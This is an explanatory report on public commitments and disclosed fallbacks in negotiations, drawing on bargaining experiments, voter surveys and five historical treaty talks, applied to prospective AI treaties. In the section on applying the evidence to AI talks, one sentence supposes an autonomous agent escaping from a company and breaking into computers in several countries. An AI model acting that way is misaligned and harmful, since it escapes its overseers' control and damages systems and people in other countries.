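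If B doesn't believe the evidence, only A's minimum falls. An even division then gives A 47.5, so admitting that it is worried has left A worse off. B may also suspect that A is exaggerating the danger to slow a rival down. As in Crawford and Sobel's model, the closer the two governments' interests are, the more they can tell each other about the danger.

Threats to walk away are also harder to believe when both sides fear that failure would be a catastrophe, because neither will easily believe that the other would choose failure over conceding a few points. But both may still commit publicly to their positions, each confident that the other will give in. Schelling suggests dividing a large issue into a series of small bargains, so that neither side has to stake much on the other's good faith at once. Two governments might begin by exchanging test results for a few models, then add inspections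 if the exchanges go well. Each step would give them some evidence about what the other was willing to accept, and neither would lose much if it had misjudged the other.

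## What do experiments and statistical studies show about bargaining in public?

In theory, a negotiator can gain leverage by making a demand public and lose it by disclosing the minimum they would accept. Researchers have tested parts of both ideas using students, survey respondents and records of real negotiations. None of the studies below directly tests a tiered position, so applying their findings to one is partly guesswork.

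### Opening figures and disclosed values

People's judgments shift towards the first number they hear, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In *First Offers as Anchors* (2001), Galinsky and Mussweiler ran three experiments on simulated price negotiations. Whichever side made the first offer got the better deal, whether it was buying or selling. But the advantage disappeared when the other negotiator focused on a figure that conflicted with the first offer: the first mover's alternative to a deal, the first mover's reservation price, or the negotiator's own target.

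Orr and Guthrie (2005) pooled experiments of this kind and found a correlation of about 0.5 between the opening figure and the final outcome, so opening figures accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation in outcomes. Maaravi and Levy (2017) found an exception: when one side knows what the item is worth and the other has no idea, both do better by letting the other open. If the uninformed side opens, it may ask for less than it could have got, and if the informed side opens, it reveals some of what it knows.

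If state A publicly asks for 70 points out of 100, the figure may pull the talks towards 70. If A adds that it would settle for 45, B has a second number to consider, much closer to A's reservation price. In one of Galinsky and Mussweiler's experiments, thinking about the other side's reservation price cancelled the anchoring effect, so a published fallback may well weaken the pull of the target.

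Revealing how much a deal is worth to a negotiator can also affect its terms. In *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Murnighan (1982) had pairs of people divide 100 lottery tickets. One person could win $20 and the other only $5, and each person's share of the tickets was their chance of winning their own prize. When neither knew the other's prize, they tended to split the tickets about equally. When the person with the smaller prize knew both, agreements moved towards giving that person 80 tickets, which would make each side's tickets worth an average of $4. Knowing how much the other side stood to gain gave people an argument for a larger share. A government that publicly reveals how badly it needs an AI treaty could face the same argument.

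Most treaties cover several issues, and *Beyond Dividing the Pie* (Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler, 2023) tested whether bargaining over several issues changes the role of information. In the 2021 version of the paper, participants bargained over three items at once, and on average only half of the items were worth trading. Some participants knew only their own values or costs, some knew everything, and others knew something in between. Some could make offers on any combination of items, while the rest had to bargain over each item separately.

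Bochet and colleagues found that people often traded the right items even without knowing the other side's values, but their success depended heavily on being able to make package offers. More information led to more agreements when there was little to gain from a deal. Hidden values prevent these same low-gain deals in Myerson and Satterthwaite's main example. But information could also backfire, because it encouraged people to take bigger risks.

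In the full-information version of the experiment, each side learned the other's values. A government that announces its own minimum learns nothing about anyone else's, so it can't count on the same benefit.

### Public and private messages

In the experiment in *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining* (Agranov and Tergiman, 2016), participants could talk publicly or privately. They used private messages to seek favours from whoever held power and made back-room deals when they were competing with each other, but otherwise talked in the open and shared the gains more equally. When Agranov and Tergiman then required all messages in the competitive setting to be public, competition fell and the outcomes became more equal.

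In treaty talks, the closest equivalent to this competition is probably the fear of being left out. If three of four states can go ahead without the fourth, each weaker state has a reason to approach the most powerful one privately and offer to accept less than the others. Under a consensus rule, no state can be left out, so there's less to compete for. Open talks should therefore help weaker states most when a deal doesn't need every state's signature.

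The experiment is less informative about diplomatic talks held in public. Its public messages went to the other bargainers, not to voters or journalists, so nobody had to look tough for an audience at home. A more equal split of the gains also doesn't mean that bargainers reach agreement more often.

### What voters punish

Real crises are a poor guide to how voters treat a leader who backs down. Leaders who expect severe punishment avoid making threats they might have to drop, so severe punishment rarely occurs. Researchers therefore describe an invented crisis to survey respondents and randomly vary what the president says and does.

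*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) used this method with American respondents. In the story, one country invades another, and the US president either says the United States will stay out or threatens force and then doesn't use it. Approval was 16 percentage points lower after the empty threat than after staying out. The drop was larger when the president had escalated further, and it was especially evident among politically active citizens.

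In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues also tested the opposite reversal, in which a president promises to stay out of a war and then joins it. In 2014 they surveyed 2,226 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and about 370 people read each version of the story.

| What the president said | What the president did | Approval |
|---|---|---|
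| Would stay out | Stayed out | 51% |
| Would use force | Stayed out | 29% |
| Would use force | Stayed out, citing new information | 65% |
| Would use force | Used force | 53% |
| Would stay out | Used force | 41% |
| Would stay out | Used force, citing new information | 51% |

A president who backed out of a threat was 22 points less popular than one who stayed out all along (95% confidence interval 16 to 30). A president who went to war after saying the country would stay out was 12 points less popular than one who threatened force and used it (interval 4 to 19). But a president who backed out, cited new information and had the agreement of military experts was 14 points more popular than one who had never made the threat. A follow-up survey found that new intelligence and expert agreement each reduced the penalties for inconsistency on their own.

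The sample was young, with 86% of respondents under 44 compared with 44% of American adults, although Levy and colleagues found similar results when they analysed different groups separately. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), a replication that hasn't been peer-reviewed, reports a survey from the summer of 2021. It also found a penalty for backing out, but none for backing in, so the 12-point figure looks much less reliable than the 22-point one.

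War may also be a special case. In *Promises or Policies?*, Chaudoin (2014) ran a similar experiment on international trade agreements and found that people who already had a view on the trade policy reacted little to whether their leader had kept a commitment. On this evidence, a voter who wants strict limits on AI developers will judge a treaty mostly by its limits and care little what the president demanded the year before.

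A government that signs a treaty weaker than its public minimum has technically backed in, which voters seem to punish lightly or not at all. But voters might still see it as a climbdown, and none of these surveys asked about a case like it. In AI, a government could easily cite new information as an excuse, because fresh test results or a rival's new model can change the situation every few months.

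#### Compromise after a threat

In *The Power of Compromise*, Brutger (2020) noted that these experiments usually let the president end a crisis only by carrying out the threat or dropping it, while real leaders often settle for something in between. He ran four survey experiments on Americans, the first two with 604 and 1,204 people from Mechanical Turk and the last two with 613 and 543 people from a national panel.

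In the second experiment, the president threatens to push out an invading army and sends troops to the region. Then either the two sides agree on a settlement that leaves the attacker with part of the disputed territory, or the president orders the military not to engage. In the main comparison, the attacker ends up with 20% of the territory both times, but approval was 14.4 points higher after the settlement. The gap in the first experiment was 14.9 points.

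Who proposed the settlement also mattered. Respondents from the president's own party gave their highest ratings when the president proposed it rather than accepting the foreign leader's proposal. Brutger concludes that leaders can reduce or even eliminate the loss of approval from compromising by proposing the compromise themselves. Liberal respondents favoured compromise more than conservatives did. Brutger infers in *The Power of Compromise* that Republican presidents have more room to settle, presumably because their own supporters give them some credit and liberals like the result.

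The fourth experiment used an economic dispute rather than a war. A foreign company sought more than $15 billion from the US government over a blocked project, and the government first said it would fight the claim, then settled for 20% of it. Brutger reaches the same conclusion about the value of making the proposal in both the security and economic experiments.

This was a hard test for compromise because respondents read about the threat and the retreat within a few sentences, so the inconsistency was hard to miss. But the story also made compromise easier to accept because no opposition politician called the settlement a surrender. The 14- and 15-point gaps are between settling and doing nothing, so they don't show that voters like a settlement as much as a threat carried out.

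Brutger's results weaken the idea that a public demand binds the leader who makes it. In the earlier example, A demanded 60 and its leader lost half a point at home for each point of shortfall, which raised A's minimum from 30 to 40. If proposing the compromise halves that cost, the minimum is only

$$\frac{30+0.25\times60}{1+0.25}=36$$

and if it removes the cost altogether, the minimum falls back to 30. B can work this out as well. It may respond to a tough public demand by waiting for A's leader to propose something weaker and take the credit for it. The two leaders could also compete to be the one who proposes the deal, although a joint announcement might let both claim it.

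If voters forgive a leader who proposes a sensible compromise, rival public demands should do less damage than the prisoner's dilemma in *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining* suggests.

### Evidence from real negotiations

In *Public commitment strategies in intergovernmental negotiations on the EU Constitutional Treaty*, Dorussen, Lenz and Ward (2007) studied the public commitments governments made during the final, intergovernmental stage of the treaty talks. Governments were most likely to make them when their voters disliked the draft treaty but many were still undecided. Other governments generally accommodated these commitments quickly.

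Public commitments were less likely to change anything when voters at home were fairly positive about the draft, or when they were negative and had already decided. In the latter case, public statements also made deadlock more likely. Dorussen and colleagues link public commitments to uncertainty about audience costs. If voters have already made up their minds, other governments can read the polls and learn little from a speech. If many are undecided, the speech itself might turn them against the treaty, so a quick concession is a small sacrifice to reduce that risk.

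They also warn of selection bias, because the governments that go public and the issues they choose are not typical. In an invented example, governments make 20 demands, 10 easy to grant and 10 hard. Easy demands succeed 90% of the time and hard ones 20%, whether or not governments make them in public. If governments go public with eight easy demands and two hard ones, 76% of the public demands succeed, compared with 34% of the private ones. Going public then seems to more than double the chance of success, even though it has no effect.

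#### Where the bargaining goes when the doors open

*Negotiating with your mouth full* (Kleine and Huntington, 2024) is about what ministers do when the public can watch them. The Council of the European Union, where national ministers agree EU laws, has gradually opened its sessions, and since 2009 the EU's treaties have required it to debate and vote on draft laws in public. Kleine and Huntington compiled a dataset of every Council meeting from 1990 to 2019, including the informal breaks in each and the topics ministers discussed.

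Nobody takes minutes during these breaks. Ministers came to use them much more over the three decades, particularly at lunchtime, and often to discuss controversial subjects. The breaks were more common where the formal sessions had become more transparent and where governments had reason to fear Eurosceptic campaigns at home. The EU also grew from 12 members to 28 over the same period, so some of the increase might have come from formal meetings becoming unwieldy, though that would less easily explain the link with Euroscepticism. *How lunch breaks reduce transparency and help EU leaders reach agreement*, the same pair's summary of the research, argues that the lunches do make agreement easier but reduce public scrutiny.

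Secrecy also persisted in investment disputes despite attempts at reform. Hafner-Burton, Steinert-Threlkeld and Victor (2016), in *Predictability Versus Flexibility*, examined 246 cases between foreign investors and governments that ended at a World Bank arbitration centre between 1972 and early 2012. The parties kept the outcome secret in two-fifths of them. Settlements made up 64% of the secret outcomes, and the parties later published only 6% of those settlements in full. Hafner-Burton and colleagues argue that secrecy lets a government bargain hard without publicising that it treated an investor badly. They found no statistical evidence that years of pressure for openness had changed the parties' incentives.

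These two studies suggest that requiring open talks on AI would move some of the bargaining, perhaps the most important part, elsewhere. Neither measures whether the resulting deals were better or worse than deals negotiated openly would have been.

#### Who pays for a private deal

*Measuring the Cost of Privacy* does measure something close to this, using disputes at the World Trade Organization (WTO) between 1995 and 2011. When one member accuses another of breaking trade rules, the two can settle privately early on or continue to a public ruling. WTO members are generally supposed to treat each other's exports equally, so if a country removes an illegal barrier to a product, all exporters of that product should benefit.

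The complaining country gained disproportionately more trade than other members after private settlements, but not after public rulings. The gap was also significantly smaller when other countries had taken part in the dispute as third parties, which critics say makes settlement less likely.

Disputes that settle early may differ from those that go to a ruling. Perhaps complainants settle when they see a deal that favours their own exporters, so privacy may be only part of the explanation. Still, the study compares trade in specific products, so it measures what countries gained rather than how satisfied they said they were.

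### How much of this applies to AI talks

A student who refuses a bad offer in an experiment gives up a few dollars. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Andersen and colleagues (2011) offered villagers in north-east India shares of sums worth up to several months' wages. At the highest stakes, the villagers almost never refused, even when the offers were low. Experiments with small sums may therefore exaggerate how often negotiators walk away out of pride. But a government that accepts weak limits on a rival's AI may have reason to fear what the rival will do with it, while the villagers had no reason to fear what the other person would do with the rest of the money.

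Anchoring should affect diplomats less than students, since governments have months to prepare and employ officials to work out what each term is worth. Compute thresholds could be an exception. Delegates will have few independent grounds for choosing between $10^{25}$ and $10^{26}$ FLOPs, so the first figure in a serious draft could be hard to change.

The finding on package offers seems more likely to apply to an AI treaty, because it comes from people bargaining over several issues without knowing each other's values. But it involved two people trading three goods, while an AI treaty would have to satisfy more than two governments, and the value of its terms would depend on one another.

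The surveys by Tomz, Levy and Brutger are harder to apply to AI agreements. The respondents were American, and the scenarios involved invasions or, in one case, a lawsuit. China's leaders don't face competitive elections, so an American negotiator can't use the surveys to estimate how much a retreat would hurt them. Even in the United States, most voters would struggle to judge whether a treaty had met a promise about training compute. Senators, AI companies and security officials would probably be better placed to punish a retreat, and they know more about the terms and have strong views on them. If Chaudoin's result holds for these groups, they will care more about the terms than about whether the president was consistent.

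The EU results come from governments that negotiate with each other constantly and can return a concession on many other issues. The United States and China have fewer issues on which to do so and far less trust, so if one made a public demand of the kind that EU members quickly accommodate, the other might respond with a public demand of its own. There are also too few leading AI powers for a statistical study of their talks to average out the peculiarities of each case.

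The WTO result depends less on who is bargaining. Two governments that settle something in private have strong reasons to protect their own interests and little reason to protect anyone else's. The US-China channel for AI incidents is already a private arrangement of this kind. If an autonomous agent escaped from an American company and broke into computers in several countries, Beijing might get a warning, but Brazil and Indonesia would have to find out for themselves. Letting other states take part might correct this, though if the WTO's critics are right, it would also make an agreement harder to reach.

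## What happened in past treaty talks when a state's fallback became known?

Experiments can show how people react to a disclosed number, but not how a government reacts when it learns how little another government would accept. Five well-documented negotiations give some idea of how governments react. In one, codebreakers read a delegation's fallback terms, in another, a negotiator offered a compromise his government hadn't approved, and in the other three, governments published their own terms. Each outcome has at least one plausible explanation other than the disclosure.

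### The Washington Naval Conference, 1921–22

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were racing to build battleships. Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington on 12 November 1921 by listing the ships each country should scrap (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Harding and Hughes, 1921). The United States would give up about 846,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers), Britain about 583,000 and Japan about 449,000, counting ships still under construction. None of them would start a new capital ship for ten years. After that, the United States and Britain could each replace old ships up to a total of 500,000 tons, and Japan up to 300,000. This 10:10:6 ratio was the American target, and Hughes offered no alternative.

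Japan's navy wanted a 10:10:7 ratio of American, British and Japanese naval strength. The historian Sadao Asada explains in *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994) that Japanese planners thought the US Navy needed an advantage of 1.5 to one to cross the Pacific and win. If Japan had 70% of American strength, the US advantage would be 1.43 to one, just below that threshold. At 60%, it would be 1.67 to one.

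The Americans soon learned that Japan would settle for less, because Hughes could read its private fallback positions. Herbert Yardley's codebreaking bureau had solved the telegrams in which Tokyo set out the lowest ratio it would accept, according to the National Security Agency's *United States Cryptologic History*. Yardley printed the main telegram in his 1931 memoir, *The American Black Chamber*. In it, on 28 November, Tokyo told its delegates to try for 10 to 6.5 if they couldn't get 10 to 7. If that failed too, they could accept 10 to 6, but should then try to secure a freeze or reduction of military bases in the Pacific. They were to avoid a fourth proposal if at all possible.

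On 2 December, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, the head of the Japanese delegation, met Hughes and the British delegate Arthur Balfour. Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation* records a 1936 State Department meeting at which an American official read out the unpublished minutes. Kato said he believed Japan was entitled to 70%, and asked for help in justifying 60% to his own people. He said it would help if the United States agreed not to add to its fortifications and naval bases in Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii. Japan would do the same on several of its islands. He also wanted to keep the *Mutsu*, a battleship that had just entered service but was on Hughes's scrap list. Hughes replied that he could consider a freeze on fortifications and bases only if Japan accepted the whole American plan, including a separate treaty on the Pacific.

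They settled on roughly these terms. The final limits were 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan, or 60% of each of the other two limits. Japan kept the *Mutsu*, and the other two received extra new ships in return. Japan also got the freeze on bases, although it did not cover Hawaii. A newspaper report of 14 December, preserved in Papers Past's *The Naval Ratio*, called Japan's acceptance of the ratio "unconditional", but according to the minutes, Kato asked for something in return.

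The freeze was very valuable to Japan, and the United States gave up little by agreeing to it. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that Hughes accepted it because he correctly expected Congress to refuse to pay for major bases in Guam and the Philippines anyway. Without those bases, the American fleet would struggle to fight near Japan, so the freeze left Japan dominant in the western Pacific. Asada reports that Kato thought the bases mattered more than haggling over the ratio.

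The codebreaking probably contributed less than its fame suggests. NSA concludes that it helped American negotiators hold out for 60%, but that this ratio might have emerged anyway. Britain and the United States both demanded it, and the New York Times had guessed Japan's breaking point without access to the telegrams. According to Asada, Kato decided almost as soon as he heard Hughes's speech that Japan had to accept. He had told a parliamentary committee in 1919 that Japan couldn't compete with American shipbuilding, so he expected to do badly without a treaty. At most, Japan lost the difference between 70% and 60% because of the leak, which at the final limits was 52,500 tons, or one and a half large battleships.

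Two later naval conferences suggest that reading the other side's telegrams has limited value. British codebreakers read the major American and Japanese codes during the Geneva conference of 1927, but the talks collapsed because the governments wanted incompatible things. At the London conference of 1930, Britain seems to have read every other delegation's messages, but Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald had conceded many of the American demands beforehand, hoping to win support for wider disarmament.

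A Japanese naval study of about 1923 recommended publicising Japan's demands at home before the next conference, so that public opinion would stand behind the delegates. The navy did this before the London talks, campaigning openly for a 70% ratio in the smaller classes of warship. Japan got 69.75% overall, but only 60% in heavy cruisers, the class its admirals cared about most. The compromise caused a political crisis, and in November 1930 a nationalist gunman shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who later died of his wounds. Publicising the demand may have won Japan a better ratio, but it also made it dangerous for the government to accept a good offer that fell short of the demand.

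### The nuclear test ban, 1958–63

In 1958 the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests and stopped testing while they talked. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), by the American defence research organisation CNA, notes that this informal halt lasted nearly three years before Moscow resumed testing in September 1961. It attributes the end of the halt to uncertainty about verification, domestic pressure to test again, and each side's wish to look better than the other in public.

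Verification was the hardest issue because a small underground explosion could look like an earthquake to observers abroad, though their instruments could detect explosions in the air fairly easily. The Western governments therefore wanted the right to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet government said the inspectors would be spies. Much of the argument was about how many inspections each country would have to accept in a year.

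| Date | Western position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12–20 | 0 |
| December 1962 | 8–10 | 2–3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2–3 |
| July 1963 | None, for a partial ban | 0 |

Most of these figures come from Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. The figure of 8 to 10 comes from President John F. Kennedy's letter to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev on 28 December 1962, which the history site Realtime1960s also reports. The gap shrank from 17 inspections to about four, but almost all the movement came from the West. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, from the US State Department's archive, describes a Soviet diplomat reading out a memorandum from Khrushchev that again set the limit at two or three inspections.

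Neither side knew the other's minimum, and a mistaken belief about the American one did some damage. In a letter of 19 December 1962, Khrushchev told Kennedy that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had said two to four inspections a year would be enough. Kennedy replied that the only number Dean remembered mentioning was between eight and ten. Khrushchev later told the American editor Norman Cousins that he had used the lower figure to persuade his own ministers to accept three, and that the Americans had made him look foolish. If so, he raised his offer from zero to meet a fallback that didn't exist, and then had good reason not to raise it again.

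The Americans may have been hard to read because they disagreed among themselves about how many inspections they needed, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. By March 1963 some observers thought the remaining gap in numbers was silly. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* argued that by asking for seven inspections, the United States had tacitly admitted it needed only a minimal number. But the two sides also hadn't agreed on what an inspection would involve, including how large an area inspectors could search.

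The Western fallback, by contrast, was public. In 1959 President Dwight Eisenhower had suggested starting with a ban on atmospheric tests, and Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, made a similar offer in 1961. In August 1962 the two governments presented two draft treaties in Geneva. The first banned all tests and required inspections, while the second, the fallback, banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water and required no inspections. The Soviet Union rejected both.

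Eleven months later, the Soviet Union accepted the weaker treaty, a partial test ban. On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev told the American and British envoys in Moscow that he was withdrawing even his offer of two or three inspections. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* quotes the American envoy, Averell Harriman, as reporting that there was "obviously no use arguing". He and his British colleague said that their governments would prefer a full ban but could accept a partial one as a first step. The three countries signed the partial ban on 5 August, 21 days after the talks began. ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty (LTBT)* (2016), a collection of diplomats' recollections, says that the Western powers had long favoured a partial ban as the alternative.

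Khrushchev could have had a treaty without inspectors since at least 1961, so realising this may have influenced him but doesn't explain the timing. Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate China, his rival for leadership of the communist world, by getting as many countries as possible to sign a treaty that China would refuse. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also frightened both governments.

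The partial ban probably made a full ban harder to get. It ended most of the radioactive fallout that had made testing unpopular, so the public lost interest. Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground tests to win the support of his military chiefs, and this gave the weapons laboratories a stake in continuing them. Well over half of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear tests took place after 1963. A comprehensive treaty didn't open for signature until 1996 and still hasn't entered into force.

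However, the fallback could only have significantly delayed a full ban if one was within reach in 1963, and there is little sign that it was. Khrushchev had withdrawn his offer of three inspections, and Kennedy would have needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty whose verification many senators already thought too weak. The Western governments probably gave up only a small chance of a full ban in return for stopping the fallout.

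### Intermediate-range missiles, 1981–87

In the late 1970s, the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of western Europe. In 1979, NATO decided to deploy 572 American missiles in Europe starting in 1983, unless negotiations made this unnecessary. Some would be slow cruise missiles and the rest fast Pershing II ballistic missiles.

On 18 November 1981, President Ronald Reagan announced the American target. The United States would cancel its deployment if the Soviet Union dismantled all its SS-20s and two older types of missile. Under this "zero option", Moscow would destroy hundreds of existing missiles, while NATO would give up missiles it hadn't yet deployed. A writer in The Foreign Service Journal (2012) compared it to offering a bucket of ashes for a bucket of diamonds.

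Some supporters of the proposal wanted it to fail. *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, a chapter in a biography of the American negotiator Paul Nitze, quotes Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger telling a White House meeting that the Soviets would "certainly reject" the idea, and that the United States would look good whatever they did. Douglas MacEachin, a senior CIA official quoted by History News Network, said some of the proposal's designers believed Moscow would refuse it, leaving NATO free to deploy. The directive that made the proposal official policy gave negotiators no fallback.

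In July 1982, Nitze proposed a fallback of his own while walking in the hills near Geneva with his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky. He showed Kvitsinsky four papers that nobody in Washington had approved. One was based on the assumption that Moscow would never accept the zero option. The compromise they worked out would have left each side with 75 missile launchers in Europe. The Soviet Union would have kept some SS-20s, and the United States would have deployed cruise missiles but no Pershing IIs.

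Both governments rejected the proposal. According to Time's *Playing Nuclear Poker*, Weinberger and his aide Richard Perle persuaded Reagan not to give up the Pershing II, and the Kremlin probably thought it could keep American missiles out of Europe altogether. A White House official, Richard Boverie, warned that Nitze might have undercut the zero option by informally discussing an alternative. The theory supports his concern, because Moscow now knew that the chief American negotiator would settle for less than the president was demanding. The New York Times made details of the walk public in January 1983.

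At the end of March 1983, Reagan offered an official fallback that would let each side have the same number of warheads, with zero still the ultimate aim. Moscow didn't accept this either. It was waiting to see whether western European governments, which faced large protests, would go through with the deployment.

In the last weeks before the deployment, Soviet officials misused a private offer in another way. Time's *A Soviet Walkout* describes Kvitsinsky telling Nitze that Moscow would agree if the United States proposed equal reductions of 572, which would have cancelled the entire NATO deployment. Nitze warned him that Washington wouldn't turn a Soviet proposal into an American one. Within days, Soviet ambassadors were telling NATO governments that the idea had come from Nitze. The trick didn't work, and the West German parliament approved the Pershing IIs on 22 November. Soviet negotiators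 walked out the next day.

In December 1987, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that went further than the 1981 demand. It eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, wherever they were based. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

Deploying the American missiles improved Washington's position, since Moscow could no longer block them by refusing to agree. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Reagan's Zero Option* concludes that the Soviets "folded" once the missiles arrived, but Moscow didn't accept zero for almost four years after the deployment began. By then it was led by Gorbachev, who wanted to cut military spending and improve relations with the West. ADST's *The INF Treaty, Part II* (2016) shows that the details remained difficult under him. He at first resisted giving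 up Soviet missiles in Asia and worried that West Germany's older Pershing I missiles could be upgraded.

Boverie's fear therefore proved wrong, or at least premature. Moscow knew by 1983 that the United States would accept less than the zero option, but the United States still got the zero option. If Moscow had accepted either Nitze's or Reagan's compromise, that outcome would presumably have been lost. The known fallback did no lasting harm partly because Soviet leaders overestimated their chances of stopping the deployment altogether.

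### The EU's climate pledge, 2007–09

The European Union came closest to publishing a tiered position of the kind a state might announce before AI talks. In March 2007, more than two years before the Copenhagen climate conference, its leaders committed the EU to cutting greenhouse gas emissions to at least 20% below 1990 levels by 2020, whatever other countries did. They offered a 30% cut if other developed countries committed to comparable reductions and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately.

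The EU never made public the weakest global agreement it would sign. It published a 20% emissions cut that it would make regardless of what others did, and a larger cut that it would make under certain conditions. It wrote the 20% cut into law soon afterwards, with the main political deal in December 2008, so other governments could be sure of that cut a year before they met in Copenhagen.

The conference produced a short political accord instead of a treaty. The leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the main terms in a meeting that the EU didn't attend. The United States pledged to cut its emissions to about 17% below 2005 levels, which is only 3% or 4% below 1990 levels. China offered to reduce its emissions per unit of economic output, not its total emissions. The EU decided that these offers weren't comparable and kept its own pledge at 20%.

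The EU never moved to the higher tier, though it repeated the offer in January 2010 and again in the 2012 amendment to the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty. Australia, which had published a 5% target with conditional tiers of 15% and 25%, also stayed at 5%.

This conditional offer gave other countries very little reason to respond, so it is weak evidence that conditional offers don't work. The extra ten percentage points amounted to roughly 0.56 billion tonnes a year, or about 1% of world emissions. The main obstacle to a stronger American pledge was Congress, where a climate bill had passed the House of Representatives but not the Senate. No senator was likely to support a much more expensive climate law in return for a reduction of that size.

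The condition was also vague. The EU never set a formula for "comparable" or a number for "adequately", so other governments couldn't tell exactly what they had to do for the EU to adopt the 30% target. This may have been deliberate. Poland and several other member states opposed a higher target, while ministers from Britain, France and Germany publicly argued for it in 2010. A vague condition let them all support the same offer in 2007 and argue about it later.

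Meanwhile, the higher tier became cheaper. The recession of 2008–09 cut industrial output, and by 2009 emissions were already about 17% below 1990 levels. The European Commission estimated in 2010 that reaching 20% would cost €48 billion a year by 2020, down from an earlier estimate of €70 billion, and that reaching 30% would cost €81 billion. The higher tier would therefore have cost €11 billion a year more than the EU had originally expected to pay for the lower one, but the EU kept waiting for others. By 2020 the emissions of its 27 remaining members were roughly 31% below 1990 levels, partly because of the pandemic, so the EU delivered about what it had offered without getting anything in return.

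#### Conditional pledges before Paris

The EU dropped the two-tier format before the 2015 Paris conference. In October 2014, its leaders agreed on a single target of cutting emissions by at least 40% by 2030. In 2020, they raised that target to 55% without making the increase depend on what other countries did.

Before the Paris climate talks, each government submitted its own national pledge, and many developing countries submitted two, one of them conditional on international support. Indonesia, for example, promised to keep its 2030 emissions 29% below their expected level on its own, and up to 41% below with international support. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2015* estimated the combined effect of all the pledges.

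| Scenario for 2030 | World emissions, billion tonnes of CO₂ equivalent |
|---|---|
| Existing policies | 60 |
| Unconditional pledges kept | 56 |
| Conditional pledges kept as well | 54 |
| Path likely to limit warming to 2°C | 42 |

The conditional tiers would save two billion tonnes of emissions on top of the unconditional pledges, increasing the total savings by half. Even with every condition met, emissions would still be 12 billion tonnes above the 2°C path.

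The EU was trying to get rivals to match its effort, whereas countries such as Indonesia were asking for money and technology to support their own. A donor can meet that kind of condition without changing its own climate policy, and the country making the offer gains something concrete if the donor does. These offers had a similar weakness to the EU's, though, because few said how much support would trigger the higher tier. In 2022 Indonesia raised its unconditional target to 31.89% and its conditional target to 43.2%, but the part that depended on outside help was almost as large as before.

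A conditional tier can also be hard to judge afterwards. If a country exceeds its unconditional target, the extra emissions cut might come from foreign aid, a recession or cheaper solar panels. Without an agreed test, nobody can say whether the other side met the condition.

### The transatlantic trade mandate, 2013–16

In June 2013, EU governments authorised the Commission to negotiate the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP) with the United States and gave it a confidential 18-page mandate. Critics said the talks could weaken food standards and let companies sue governments in private tribunals. In July 2014, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into the secrecy of the talks. The Council published the mandate that October.

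The release showed the public what the EU was aiming for, but American negotiators learned almost nothing from it because a leaked copy had been online since 2013. The Commission was to seek the removal of nearly all tariffs, better access to public contracts and closer cooperation between regulators. The mandate had one flat exclusion, for audiovisual services such as film and television. France had refused to approve the mandate without it, and its threat was credible because a trade deal that endangered cultural diversity would need unanimous support.

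The mandate did not reveal the minimum terms the EU would accept. For instance, it recognized that the most sensitive products might need special treatment, but did not identify the products on which the EU would give way. The inclusion of investment tribunals would depend on a "satisfactory solution" and the final balance of the agreement. The Commission began publishing many of its own proposed texts in 2015, but withheld its tariff offers and the joint drafts that showed American positions. In May 2016, Greenpeace published 248 leaked pages, including joint drafts and an internal EU note on the state of the talks. These pages came closer to disclosing tactics than anything the Council had released.

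The trade talks between the EU and the United States (TTIP) produced no agreement. About 150,000 people and organisations answered a public consultation on investment tribunals in 2014, and most were hostile. The Commission then proposed replacing the tribunals with a permanent investment court, an idea the American government disliked. By August 2016, ministers in France and Germany were calling the talks a failure, and negotiations stopped after Donald Trump won that year's presidential election. In 2019 the Council declared the negotiating mandate obsolete.

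Publication does not explain the failure well. The protests began before October 2014, and were partly about secrecy. The two sides also disagreed on substance, especially public contracts and farm products. By comparison, the Council kept the mandate for the EU's trade agreement with Canada secret until December 2015, after the main negotiations had ended, and the parties signed in October 2016. But that deal almost collapsed when the Belgian region of Wallonia objected to the same investment tribunals, so secrecy during the talks had only postponed the argument. The comparison is also only a rough one, because Canada was a much smaller partner and its government badly wanted the agreement.

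### How the cases differ

| Talks | What became known | To whom | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval limits | Japan's private list of fallbacks | American codebreakers, 1921 | Japan got its third choice, with most of the freeze on bases it wanted |
| Test ban | Two Western draft treaties | Everyone, 1962 | Moscow took the weaker draft in 1963 |
| Missiles | A public demand for zero and an unapproved compromise | Moscow, 1982; everyone, 1983 | Both sides accepted zero in 1987 |
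| Climate | A 20% cut and a conditional 30% | Everyone, 2007 | The EU stayed at 20% |
| Trade | The EU's aims and one exclusion | Everyone, by leak in 2013 and officially in 2014 | No agreement |

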